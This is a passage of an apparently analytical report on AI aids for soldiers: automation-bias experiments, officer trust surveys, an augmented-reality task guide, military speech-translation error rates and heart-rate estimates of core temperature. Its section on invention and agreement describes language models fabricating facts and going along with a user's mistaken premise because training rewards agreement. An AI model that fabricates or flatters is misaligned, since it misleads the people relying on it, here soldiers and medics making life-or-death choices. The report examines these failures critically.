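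In both experiments, people were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally". This suggests that bad advice would more easily lead people to hold fire than to shoot. Their reluctance to switch to "enemy" would protect civilians from a false alarm, but it could also lead a soldier to dismiss a correct warning.

### Experience, skill and resistance to advice

People don't always follow machines as readily as Holbrook's participants did. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on its shape. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly described the adviser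 as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, including rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. An adviser that is right half the time disagrees with a two-way choice about half the time, so if almost nobody switched after agreement, people switched in about 46 percent of the rounds with disagreement. That is closer to Holbrook's figures but still lower. The remaining gap may have to do with whether people could check the advice. In the easier rounds, the aircraft image showed enough for people to work out the right answer, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had disappeared.

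Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. They estimated that people with the lowest combined scores switched after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with middle scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. They interpret this to mean that beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it more appropriately.

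Switching to follow advice helps or hurts depending on whether the advice is right, so the share of switches that were improvements is a better measure than the switching rate of whether people know when to accept advice. Among people who had done poorly in practice rounds, that share rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased. This supports the idea that experience teaches people when to accept advice, although people with more AI experience may differ in other ways.

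Skill at the task also affected how often people switched their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many had little reason to stick with their own answers.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public, in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds compared with 9.0 percent. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers'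 statistical model gives about 8 percent for the cadets and 18 percent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice about 45 percent of the time, but that figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. The cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions had an AI adviser, so there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The researchers counted 516, and counting only disagreements should have given about half as many. The experiment is therefore good evidence that cadets resist wrong advice, but it shows little about whether they neglect right advice.

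The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI explain the cadets' advantage. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 percent. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the study design cannot separate the effect of a West Point education from differences in who attends. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

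Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the matched public. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it did not help the cadets in this experiment because the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Soldiers who learn to trust tested equipment will depend on whoever describes it to be honest and to have tested it in conditions like theirs.

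Familiarity with an adviser does not seem to stop people from being swayed by the advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months in a command simulation. They then had to decide how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. They had five options, with total deaths between four and six million. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths. In response, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice.

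The adviser then gave the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice changed it again. Sixteen returned to their original choice. The dilemma has no right answer, so these changes are evidence that the advice influenced the cadets, but not that it led them into error. Some cadets might also have changed their minds only because the researchers asked again, and the study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice for comparison. Still, if an assistant presents considerations one at a time, users may give too much weight to the most recent one. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values together.

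### What people say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Navy war colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system, with features varied at random, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust working with it. According to his account for the Modern War Institute, officers trusted a system more when it was precise, did not kill, worked under human supervision and complied with international law. They also considered civilian casualties, protection of their own forces and mission success. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

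A month later, nearly 500 students training to become officers took the same kind of survey. They trusted the systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with inaccurate ones, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission. Since junior leaders would use a worn assistant more directly than generals, an army should not assume that its squads and platoons will be as cautious as its senior officers.

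*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the survey asked officers only to rate an imaginary system, not to use one. Lushenko first described what appears to be the same October 2023 survey as a study of teaming on the battlefield, then presented it as evidence about strategic decisions. He argues that officers apply similar considerations at every level of war. That may be true, but rating an imaginary system is very different from following a recommendation during an ambush.

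Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers can approve systems they do not trust. An officer might do so because the alternatives are worse or because superiors expect it. Approval would then not reliably indicate trust, and officers' doubts would do little to protect them from bad advice.

In the aircraft experiment, cadets and the public had almost the same average score on questions about trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, and in the statistical model, neither attitudes to AI nor knowledge of it reliably predicted who would follow wrong advice. Similarly, participants in the tank-search experiment described earlier put equal trust in two kinds of software that affected their performance very differently.

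People's opinions of a particular machine may be more informative than whether they trust AI in general. In Holbrook's experiments, people who considered the robot intelligent were more likely to follow it. An army using a questionnaire should therefore ask soldiers how often they think the assistant is right on a specific task, and compare their answers with its test results on that task.

Other behavioural measures show that trust can depend on things unrelated to accuracy. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 people guided aircraft past a danger zone while a software agent suggested routes that they could accept, reject or ignore. As the title states, people trusted low-rank, human-like agents more. If soldiers react the same way, the earlier proposal to give robots the equivalent of a rank could change how often they take a robot's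 advice, even when the advice is the same.

### Language models as task guides

Telling friend from enemy is a narrow task, but a language model can also guide someone through a procedure such as bandaging a wound. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, supported such assistants through its Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance programme. *Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal AR Personal Assistant* (McGowan, Rulff and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, TIM, which runs with a HoloLens 2 headset.

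TIM uses the headset's cameras and other sensors to recognise objects, their condition and the wearer's actions. It stores each object's location in the room so that it can point to one that has left the camera's view. A separate component infers which step the wearer has reached. One version does this with a graph that links each step to the conditions it requires. In a cooking test, the step "spread nut butter" is complete once the system recognises a tortilla with nut butter on it. If a required condition is missing, the system can warn that the wearer has skipped a step.

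Language models then adapt the guidance. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, shortens the written instructions and adds the locations of objects, such as "the red cup in your left hand". A version of GPT-4 that accepts images compares the wearer's actions with the task description and a list of common errors. These models are several generations old, so newer ones would probably make different and fewer mistakes. The division of labour is still instructive because ordinary software keeps track of the steps, so the language model does not have to track the whole procedure.

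McGowan and colleagues applied TIM to battlefield medicine, using video of a trainee sealing a chest wound. The system correctly recognised each step, with more confidence for some than for others. The researchers call their findings qualitative, and the recognition test did not compare medics' treatment with and without the assistant. It therefore shows that the software could follow a procedure under training conditions, but not that a casualty would receive better care. The researchers acknowledge that the models may also perform differently in other lighting, which matters to a medic working at night.

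Their second application, helping aircraft copilots, shows why a comparison is necessary. One participant made the same simulated flight three times. In one procedure, the error rate fell from over 70 percent on the first flight to zero on the second, while errors appeared in another procedure. The researchers acknowledge that the participant may simply have learned from repetition. The earlier studies they review generally found that headset instructions reduced errors, but their results on speed were mixed. Fewer errors would be of limited value to a medic treating severe bleeding if the treatment took much longer.

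The accuracy rule shows why a model's score on a medical exam is not enough to predict how much it would improve a medic's decisions. If a medic chooses the right treatment 85 percent of the time, a model does so 90 percent of the time and the medic accepts a fifth of its corrections, the medic's accuracy rises only to 86 percent. The exam measures *a*, but the army also needs to know *h* and *s* for medics who are tired, short of time and treating several casualties.

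A convincing trial would randomly assign medics to work from memory, from a printed card or with an assistant. It would measure how soon they stopped a casualty's bleeding, whether they placed tourniquets correctly and how often they made dangerous mistakes. In some cases the assistant should give wrong advice, to test whether medics notice.

DARPA's In the Moment programme addresses triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first. It concentrates on difficult cases where experienced people disagree, and examines whether people are more willing to delegate decisions to software that shares their priorities. A medic's willingness to delegate does not show that more casualties survive, and software that shares the medic's priorities may also overlook the same things the medic does.

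### When the soldier's model changes

A soldier may use a large model over the network and fall back on a smaller one on his vest when the link fails. Suppose, for illustration, that he is right 70 percent of the time on his own, the large model 90 percent and the small one 60 percent. With the large model, he learns to accept 80 percent of corrections, which raises his accuracy to 86 percent. If he keeps accepting corrections at that rate after the network fails, his accuracy drops to 62 percent, below the 70 percent he would manage alone.

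The small model may sound as fluent as the large one, so the soldier may not notice the switch. The display should show which model is answering, and soldiers should practise with both. With these numbers, a soldier using the combination still does better than one working unaided, as long as the large model is available more than a third of the time. As with the captain's video feed, it has to be available that often in the fights that matter. The army could also limit the small model to tasks on which tests show it is more accurate than the soldier.

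Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the rule's terms, raising *a* tends to raise *s* as well. This improves accuracy on average but leaves soldiers less prepared for the rare cases when the advice is wrong.

### Invention, agreement and stale information

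Unlike a marker on a map, a language model can invent facts in convincing prose. Because it generates probable text, its fluency is not evidence that what it writes is true. Horowitz and Kahn give the example of a model that attributes a nonexistent article to a real author. They also note that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers from ChatGPT because subtle errors were so common. Programmers can usually test code by running it, but a medic who receives an invented drug dose has no safe way to test it.

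An assistant can also sound confident about an object it has misidentified. In one of TIM's cooking tests, the recognition software mistook a jar of peanut butter for jelly. A language model given the wrong label can write a clear instruction about the wrong jar. The software could similarly confuse two packets that look alike in a medical kit. Shortening instructions carries a related risk. One of TIM's instructions is to place a tourniquet two to three inches above the wound. Omitting the distance would make the instruction easier to read but remove the detail that a hurried medic is most likely to get wrong.

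Language models may also answer a question without correcting its mistaken premise. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. If a soldier asks, "How long until the fighters in that clinic run out of ammunition?", the model may estimate a time without checking whether any fighters are there. To test for this, an army could ask the same question with and without the assumption and count how often the answer changes.

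An adviser that always agrees does not change a soldier's accuracy, because it never gives him a reason to switch. It can still do harm by making him more certain, since a soldier who feels surer of a wrong identification is less likely to look again. In Holbrook's experiments, people became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed with them at random.

Stale information is a different problem, because the answer may once have been correct. TIM's memory records an object as staying where the system last detected it unless the wearer moves it. That usually works for one person in a kitchen. On a battlefield, another medic may take the tourniquet while the wearer is looking away, and the arrow would still point to its old place. A model can also give an outdated answer if it uses a map or report that somebody has since corrected. Each answer should therefore show when the assistant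 received the information it is based on, and software can block answers that depend on data older than a set limit.

Explanations do not reliably solve these problems, since a model can explain an invented answer as fluently as a correct one. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, designs that make people check advice independently reduce automation bias best, while explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people think before they see advice, or giving advice only on request, because such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But their own participants recorded a first answer with no time limit and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed, so thinking first may not be enough when people can't check the facts afterwards.

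A medic can often check the assistant's recommendations by looking at the patient, for example to see whether blood is still flowing below a tourniquet or whether a chest seal has come loose. Either check takes less time than reading an explanation. If the assistant includes such a check with each recommendation, the medic may catch a mistake without understanding how the model made it.

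## How well speech translation works for soldiers

A soldier who speaks no Pashto can't check his phone's Pashto translation the way a medic can check advice about a tourniquet by looking at the patient. The soldier learns of a mistake only if the listener reacts oddly, and a civilian facing a rifle may be too frightened to object. Tests from 2007 show in some detail how often an older generation of military translation systems made mistakes. In its announcements of newer systems, the US Army praises their speed and convenience but gives no error rates.

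### Where errors enter

Speech translation systems usually chain three programs. Speech recognition turns the speaker's words into text, a translation program turns that text into the other language, and a speech synthesiser reads the translation aloud. Each program works only with the previous one's output, so later programs rarely correct an early mistake.

*Odds of Successful Transfer of Low-level Concepts* (Sanders, Bronsart and colleagues, 2008) gives an invented example in which "There are now landmines buried under the road to Fallujah" comes out with "no" in place of "now". A speech recogniser could cause this by mistaking a single vowel, and the translation program would then correctly translate the wrong sentence.

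The translation program adds its own errors when a word has several meanings. In PR Newswire's *CDAO Foreign Language AI Initiative Delivers Real-World Impact*, a press release about a Pentagon translation contract, staff at a US Army school complain that ordinary tools mistranslate "fires", which to soldiers means artillery and similar attacks. The speech synthesiser can mispronounce names, and it can't restore a tone of voice that the text has lost, so a listener may not know whether "You can go" is permission or a question.

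A direct system uses a single model to turn speech in one language into speech in the other. It can use tone and doesn't have to commit to a written wording first, which suits languages without a standard spelling. But it needs recordings paired with translations, which are scarcer than written text. It can still confuse "now" and "no", and unless it also produces a transcript, nobody can see where the mistake happened.

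Direct systems are also harder to score. The common automatic method turns the translated speech back into text and compares it with a human translation. Salesky, Mäder and Klinger (2021) found that this method works best for standardised languages with plenty of data. The score is therefore least dependable for the dialects where a direct system might help most.

### The chance of a faultless conversation

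Suppose the recogniser gets 92 percent of utterances right and the translation program gets 90 percent of those right. If the errors are independent, 0.92 × 0.90, or about 83 percent, of utterances are translated correctly. A short conversation at a checkpoint may need three questions and three answers. The chance that all six are translated correctly is 0.828⁶, or about 32 percent.

A translator that seems good on a single sentence can still be poor at conversation. For a 90 percent chance that six utterances are all translated correctly, each one would need about a 98.3 percent chance of being correct. Each of the two programs would then have to be right more than 99 percent of the time.

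In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a driver with a strong accent has it in every sentence. Suppose half of all conversations are in quiet conditions, where 95 percent of utterances are translated correctly, and half are in noise, where 70.6 percent are. The average is still 83 percent, but the chance of six correct utterances is now 74 percent in quiet and 12 percent in noise. A soldier who learned to trust the device in a quiet office would greatly overestimate its accuracy beside a running engine.

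### From stored phrases to two-way speech

The Phraselator, the first widely used military device, avoided most of these problems by translating very little. It was a handheld computer with stored phrases. The soldier spoke or selected an English phrase, and the device played the matching phrase in the other language. Sarich and Franco (2004), who describe it from the developers' side, report that US forces first used prototypes in Afghanistan in March 2002. The Army eventually fielded more than 2,000, at about $2,000 each, according to the U.S. Army's *Translation device eases communication problems*.

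A soldier could use the Phraselator to tell a driver to stop and get out, and could see whether he did, but the device could not translate the driver's explanation. The Voice Response Translator, a hands-free device with the same limitation, was popular with some troops. In Speech Technology's *The Art and Science of War*, one Marine said it made him important in raids because he could talk to the people there. The device's maker promised 95 to 100 percent accuracy. Mari Maeda of DARPA expected about 90 percent accuracy when users spoke clearly and kept to the subjects the software covered.

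DARPA's TRANSTAC programme aimed to translate free two-way conversation. Over several years, developers built prototypes for Iraqi Arabic, Mandarin, Farsi, Pashto, Dari and Thai, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Two-Way, Freeform, Speech-to-Speech Translation Systems for Tactical Use*. The prototypes covered tasks such as traffic checkpoints, inspections and medical screening. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. In July 2007 it brought US Marines and Iraqi Arabic speakers to its campus for laboratory and outdoor trials, according to NIST (2007).

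In one test, NIST played recorded speech to five systems and asked bilingual judges whether each important word, usually a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, had come through in the translation. Sanders and colleagues report median odds of 4.32 successes per error for English into Iraqi Arabic, which is a success rate of 81 percent. *Applying Automated Metrics to Speech Translation Dialogs* (Condon, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) reports the recognisers' word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken.

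| | English to Iraqi Arabic | Iraqi Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|
| Important words that came through, January 2007 (median system) | 61% | 71% |
| Important words that came through, July 2007 (median system) | 81% | 76% |
| Word error rate of speech recognition, July 2007 (average) | 25% | 47% |

These figures are for individual words, but the meaning of a sentence depends on several. If a sentence has five important words and errors are independent, all five would be translated correctly in about 35 percent of English sentences and 25 percent of Iraqi ones. The true shares were probably higher because errors cluster, but interrogation would still be difficult.

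The progress into Arabic looks real. The smaller gain into English may partly reflect easier recordings, since the July judges also scored dialogues that actors had re-recorded without hesitations and false starts. When Condon and colleagues compared recordings of the same sentences, the error rate for Iraqi Arabic was 51 percent in the originals and 36 percent in the re-recorded versions. For English, the error rates of three of the five systems hardly changed. Different people spoke in the two sets, so cleaner speech may not explain the whole difference.

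If the way people speak explains most of the translation errors, training can help only one side of the conversation. A soldier can practise speaking in short, clear sentences, but the driver he stops has never used the device and may be talking fast because he is afraid.

NIST also held live tests, in which role-players had ten minutes to get specific questions and answers across. These tests are closer to a soldier's task because a system loses points if people spend their time repeating themselves. It was hard to keep the conversations to the planned subjects. Condon and colleagues give the example of a driver at a checkpoint who tries to explain why he has a sack of money in the trunk. Defense News judged the five systems in one TRANSTAC test not yet ready, although one delivered an English reply in just over two seconds.

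The systems later moved from laptops to phones. In a NIST re-enactment of an Afghan checkpoint, a Marine without an interpreter used a phone to talk to a Pashto-speaking driver. The U.S. Army's *Machine Foreign Language Translation Systems bridge gap between Soldiers, locals* reports that in early 2011 the Army sent more than 100 two-way phone translators to two battalions in Afghanistan for assessment.

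### What newer systems improve and what stays difficult

Developers have since replaced the methods of 2007 with larger neural networks, including language models. The newer systems probably make better use of context. Condon and colleagues found that the old systems translated transcripts equally well whether or not the sentences formed a coherent conversation, which suggests that they did not use earlier sentences. A language model can use those sentences to determine that "it" means the sack of money.

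Language models also keep a natural voice over long texts, according to an article excerpt in *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (Hult, 2026), a post to a mailing list on language policy. This is pleasant for the listener but makes errors harder to notice. Sanders and colleagues suspected that their judges had ignored some of the words that one 2007 system added, because those words were unintelligible, whereas the words that current systems add usually make sense.

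Like language models that give advice, many current speech recognisers can invent text. During noise or a pause, they may produce a sentence that nobody spoke. The rate depends on the recogniser and the recording. Even at a rate of one utterance in 100, a squad that translated 300 utterances in a day would have a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one invented sentence.

Translating spoken dialects is still hard enough that researchers hold competitions on it. In *NADI 2026* (2026), participants build systems that translate eight Arabic dialects into English, and the organisers test them on 6,780 spoken utterances. The recordings contain spontaneous speech in real-world conditions, so they represent a checkpoint conversation better than recordings of newsreaders would, although the speakers are not frightened people beside a road.

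The Army had the same problem with French. In the U.S. Army's *Army science, technology team advances language translation in Africa* (2015), the researcher Stephen LaRocca said that commercial French software had been trained on European speakers, and that his team was only beginning to learn how well it handled African accents. The next year, the Army collected nine hours of speech from 130 people in Gabon who spoke 16 dialects, according to ExecutiveGov. That is about four minutes per person and 34 minutes per dialect, which is useful for testing and adapting a speech recogniser but far too little to train one from scratch.

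Translation is also worse for languages with little written text. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* (2025) reports that the organisation's linguists tried language models in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish, and that performance gets considerably worse in poorly resourced languages. The organisation provides human translators, so it has an interest in the result, but the finding is plausible because the models have less text to learn from in those languages.

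Names, numbers and negations are difficult to translate because a small change in sound can change the meaning. "Fifteen" resembles "fifty", and a speech recogniser may replace an unfamiliar village name with a common word. In the test that Defense News watched, the system translated an Iraqi role-player's answer as "No, we do not have terrorists, but Kasim knows one of them." Without "not", the speaker would have seemed to admit to having terrorists, and a wrong name might have sent soldiers looking for the wrong man.

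Common scores hardly register such mistakes. *NADI 2026* uses BLEU, which measures how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a human one. Suppose the human translation is the landmine sentence with "now", and the system writes "no" instead. The system gets nine of the ten single words right, seven of the nine pairs, five of the eight triples and four of the seven sequences of four. BLEU multiplies these shares and takes the fourth root:

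(9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 4/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.71.

The 2007 systems translating Iraqi speech into English averaged around 0.3. A translation that could send a patrol onto a mined road would therefore score more than twice as high as a typical one from that test. An army buying translation systems should count errors in names, numbers and negations separately, and test for them in the noise its soldiers work in.

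### Devices in 2025 and 2026

ULTRA, from the Army Research Laboratory, is probably the closest existing equivalent of a translator for a worn assistant. It translates speech to speech without a network, so jamming would not stop it. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers partner with Navy to provide expeditionary AI translation tool* (2026) reports that the laboratory had already passed the technology to soldiers and was adapting it for sailors and Marines under a one-year agreement. The Army claims that ULTRA handles military jargon and loses no accuracy offline, but the announcement gives no accuracy figure.

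Phones are a cheaper alternative. In September 2025, US soldiers in Angola tried two translation apps with Portuguese-speaking military medics. Legros (2025), in *SETAF-AF tests translation tech during Angola crisis response training*, reports that the better app translated without a tap for each sentence and kept a record of the conversation. The soldiers talked, waited while the medics read the translation, and continued.

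Participants liked the app, but the trial was easy in several respects. Portuguese is a major language, the exchange took place at the US Embassy, and both sides wanted to understand each other. Legros reports opinions but gives no count of errors. One officer was pleased that the app made sure "nothing was missed", but someone who relies on the app for the translation can't judge whether it missed anything.

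### Talking without a go-between

A squad that shares one interpreter with the rest of the platoon usually has to wait for him, and the platoon leader decides who gets him first. With a translation device on every vest, a private can question a driver immediately. The private is then the first to know what the driver said, and he decides what to pass on. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this gives him more real authority.

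The same software can shift authority up the chain of command if it sends the translation to a superior. *Intel experts field AI tools in new training exercise* (Yastrzab, 2026) describes a system that translated interrogations at an exercise in Texas in February 2026, with a processing time of about half a second, so that an observer could follow along. An observer who knows more about the case could suggest a better question. But if a captain did this for every roadside conversation, privates would soon wait for her to ask the questions.

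A stored conversation can also endanger the civilian. A record of who told soldiers about a bomb could get that person killed if an enemy obtained it. The device should therefore store no more than the unit needs, and soldiers should know what it stores before they promise anyone secrecy.

Officers have long wanted to speak directly to partner forces. During the Iraq war, the command that trained Iraqi forces urgently requested two-way speech translation, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. With such translation, an American captain can explain a plan to an Iraqi company without an interpreter, but she can also start to bypass the company's officers and instruct its soldiers directly. Those soldiers normally remain in their own army's chain of command, so she should speak to her counterpart or at least in his presence.

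Translation errors are riskier in orders between allies than in conversation. Suppose an American officer sends an allied battery the message "Be prepared to deliver fires on the north bridge by 1500." "Be prepared to" tells the battery to get ready and wait for a further order. If the translation loses that phrase, the battery may shell a bridge that the Americans are about to cross. The battery may also confuse "by 1500" with "at 1500", or read the time in a different time zone. Armies traditionally exchange liaison officers, who work at an ally's headquarters, know both armies' habits and can ask what a commander meant.

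The sender can enter the place, time and type of order in fixed fields, which each army's software can show in its own language and format. A language model then translates only the remaining free text, and the original stays attached. Before acting, the receiving officer should say what he intends to do and mark the target on the shared map. If the original and the translation disagree, a liaison officer can handle it.

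This also makes responsibility easier to establish. The American officer is responsible for the order she gave, but the battery commander acted on different words, so investigators need both texts and the confirmation. The two armies could agree in advance that nobody fires on a machine-translated order without confirming it, so that one mistranslated word is not enough to cause a strike.

### What interpreters add, and what they risk

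Armies are interested in machine translation partly because they are short of linguists. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) notes that in 2016 fewer than 500 people in the British armed forces had professional proficiency in a foreign language. In the United States, only three of eight active-duty Army special operations formations met their language target in 2023. A Navy official quoted in the ULTRA announcement hopes troops will be able to communicate "without the need for translator personnel".

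When a soldier questions a driver, a good interpreter may notice that the driver has an accent from another province, has misunderstood the question, or will not talk while his neighbour is listening. The interpreter can interrupt to warn the soldier, whereas a translation program normally keeps translating without any warning.

Understanding what someone means also takes local knowledge. Respond Crisis Translation's linguists found that language models tend to assume government institutions are safe to approach, which is often untrue for refugees. A villager who has reason to fear the police may tell a soldier "I saw nothing" even if he saw what happened. The translation would be correct, but an interpreter from the area might also explain why he said it.

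Interpreters also make mistakes, leave things out and take sides. Some civilians may speak more freely to a phone than to a local man who knows their family. In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents killed interpreters and threatened their relatives, and many interpreters who had worked for American forces waited years for visas. A device that replaces an interpreter on a routine patrol spares him the danger of being there.

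In Angola, the soldiers had three interpreters, who were often busy, and used the app when none was free. This seems a sensible way to divide the work, with the app translating simple questions, such as where the water pump is, and interpreters handling interrogations, negotiations and anything that may lead to the use of force. It works only if the unit keeps its interpreters, because a unit without them will use the app for everything.

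### Checks and the errors they miss

One way to check a translation is back-translation, in which the software translates its own output back into English and the soldier compares the result with what he said. This exposes the landmine error if he reads carefully, because "no landmines" comes back. It can miss the error with "fires", because the foreign word for flames also comes back as "fires". Back-translation is little help in checking the driver's reply, since the soldier does not know the driver's original words.

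Fixed phrases let qualified translators check every sentence beforehand. They are the best choice for warnings such as "Stop" or "Stay in the car", but they can't express anything that nobody foresaw. The soldier may also select the wrong phrase, or play a correct one to someone who speaks another language.

To confirm an answer, the soldier repeats what he understood and asks whether it is right. The question passes through the same translator, so the same mistake can occur twice. People facing armed soldiers also tend to say yes. It is better to ask the driver to give the information again in another form, such as pointing to the mined road on a map or holding up fingers for the number of men.

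| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcript before sending | Misheard words, invented sentences | Every translation error |
| Back-translation | Lost negations, wrong numbers, missing phrases | Ambiguous words that return unchanged, insulting wording, errors in the reply |
| Fixed phrases | Most translation errors, since people checked them beforehand | Wrong phrase, wrong language, anything in the reply |
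| "Is that right?" | Misunderstandings the listener notices and dares to correct | Polite or frightened agreement, a mistake that occurs twice |
| Pointing, fingers or a map | Wrong places and small numbers | Reasons, conditions, times and lies |

An imperfect check can still help a great deal. In the earlier example, 83 percent of utterances were translated correctly. Suppose a check catches two-thirds of the errors and never rejects a correct translation, and the speaker repeats each rejected sentence until it passes. About 94 percent of accepted utterances are then correct, and the chance that all six in the conversation are correct rises from 32 to 67 percent. Getting six accepted translations takes fewer than seven attempts on average.

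This assumes that each repetition has a fresh chance of success. That is reasonable when a passing truck drowned out a word, but not when the program doesn't cover the driver's dialect or always mistranslates "fires". A soldier whose sentence fails twice should rephrase it, and fetch an interpreter if that fails too.

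## Measuring the soldier's body: accuracy, use and who sees the data

A soldier can usually feel that he is overheating, but people determined to finish a march may overlook or ignore the signs, according to *Individualized estimation of human core body temperature using noninvasive measurements*. Body monitoring lets someone else, possibly the soldier's commander, notice the signs, but it also gives that person information the soldier might prefer to keep private.

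Worn sensors rarely measure what the army wants to know, such as whether a soldier is tired, ill or injured, so software has to infer it from other signals. A chest strap records the heart's electrical signal, a watch or ring shines light into the skin to follow the pulse, and an accelerometer records movement. For fatigue, the review *Non-Invasive Physiological Monitoring for Physical Exertion and Fatigue Assessment in Military Personnel* finds that movement sensors can track activity, posture, falls and lost sleep, but that software also needs heart rate or heat readings to tell activities apart and estimate energy use. For infection, *Detection of Common Respiratory Infections, Including COVID-19, Using Consumer Wearable Devices* lists resting heart rate, breathing rate, skin temperature and sleep among the useful signals. For injury, software can look for a fall or for changes in pulse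 that suggest blood loss.

### Estimating core temperature from heart rate

Researchers have tested estimates of heat strain most thoroughly. Core temperature, the temperature deep inside the body, is normally about 37 °C. In heatstroke it is at least 40 °C, and the person is confused, delirious or unconscious. Measuring core temperature directly requires a rectal probe or a swallowed thermometer pill, so armies can't do it for everyone every day.

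The US Army Research Institute of Environmental Medicine (USARIEM) developed an algorithm that needs only heart rate. USARIEM's *Core Body Temperature Estimation From Heart Rate* explains that it uses a Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track something they can observe only through noisy signals. The heart beats faster in a hot body partly because it has to send more blood to the skin for cooling. The filter starts from an assumed temperature, usually 37.1 °C, and repeats the same steps every minute:

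1. It assumes that core temperature is about the same as a minute ago.
2. It works out the heart rate to expect at that temperature.
3. It compares this with the measured heart rate and moves the estimate a little way towards agreement.

The new estimate is *c* + *K*(*H* − *h*(*c*)), where *c* is the previous estimate, *H* is the measured heart rate, *h*(*c*) is the expected heart rate, and *K* determines how strongly the filter reacts. If *K* is 0.001 °C per beat, a heart rate 20 beats above the expected one raises the estimate by 0.02 °C in that minute. A short sprint therefore barely changes the estimate, but an hour of hard marching changes it noticeably.

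An estimate of body temperature based on heart rate can be wrong because fear, caffeine or a fever can raise the heart rate, just as hard work in the heat does. After a soldier collapses, his heart slows and the estimate falls, although he may still be dangerously hot. Medics therefore need a real thermometer once treatment begins.

### How accurate the estimate is

*Estimation of human core temperature from sequential heart rate observations* (2013) describes a model that estimates core temperature from heart rate. It was fitted to data from 17 volunteers on a 24-hour military exercise, then tested on 83 people in laboratory and field studies, with more than 52,000 observations. On average the estimate was 0.03 °C too low, with a standard deviation of 0.32 °C, and 95 percent of estimates were within 0.63 °C of the measured value. The paper warns that the model does not replace direct measurement.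 According to slides by Buller, the USARIEM researcher who led the work, the validation studies included US Marines in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Later tests found similar or larger errors. Lignier, Tourula and colleagues (2026) collected the table's figures in *Validation of the ECTemp™ algorithm in construction workers* and also ran the test on construction workers. *Estimated and measured core temperature responses to high-intensity warm weather military training* (2020) covers the Royal Marines recruits. *Validity of a noninvasive estimation of deep body temperature* (Hunt, Buller and colleagues, 2019) covers the men in bomb-disposal suits, and *Test and Evaluation of Heart Rate Derived Core Temperature Algorithms* (Hagen, Himmler and colleagues, 2020) covers the college football players.

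| People tested | Number | Average error | Range of about 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Marines recruits, "warm" group | 11 | 0.34 °C too high | −0.44 to +1.12 °C |
| Royal Marines recruits, "hot" group | 10 | 0.10 °C too low | −0.83 to +0.63 °C |
| Men in bomb-disposal suits | 8 | 0.01 °C too high | −0.63 to +0.65 °C |
| College football players | 13 | 0.11 °C too low | −1.00 to +0.79 °C |
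| Construction workers with chest straps | 102 | 0.16 °C too low | −0.75 to +0.43 °C |

In the football study, the estimate was less accurate in leaner players, which matters for infantry. The construction study is the largest here but provides little evidence about emergencies, since no worker's temperature exceeded 39.1 °C. A rugged smartwatch did about as well as the chest strap in that study, although the workers' heart rates were not close to their maximum.

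### How often an alarm would miss a hot soldier

Suppose an army sets an alarm to sound when the estimate reaches *A*. If a soldier's true temperature is *T* and the errors follow a bell curve with the 2013 figures, the alarm misses him with probability

Φ((*A* − *T* + 0.03)/0.32),

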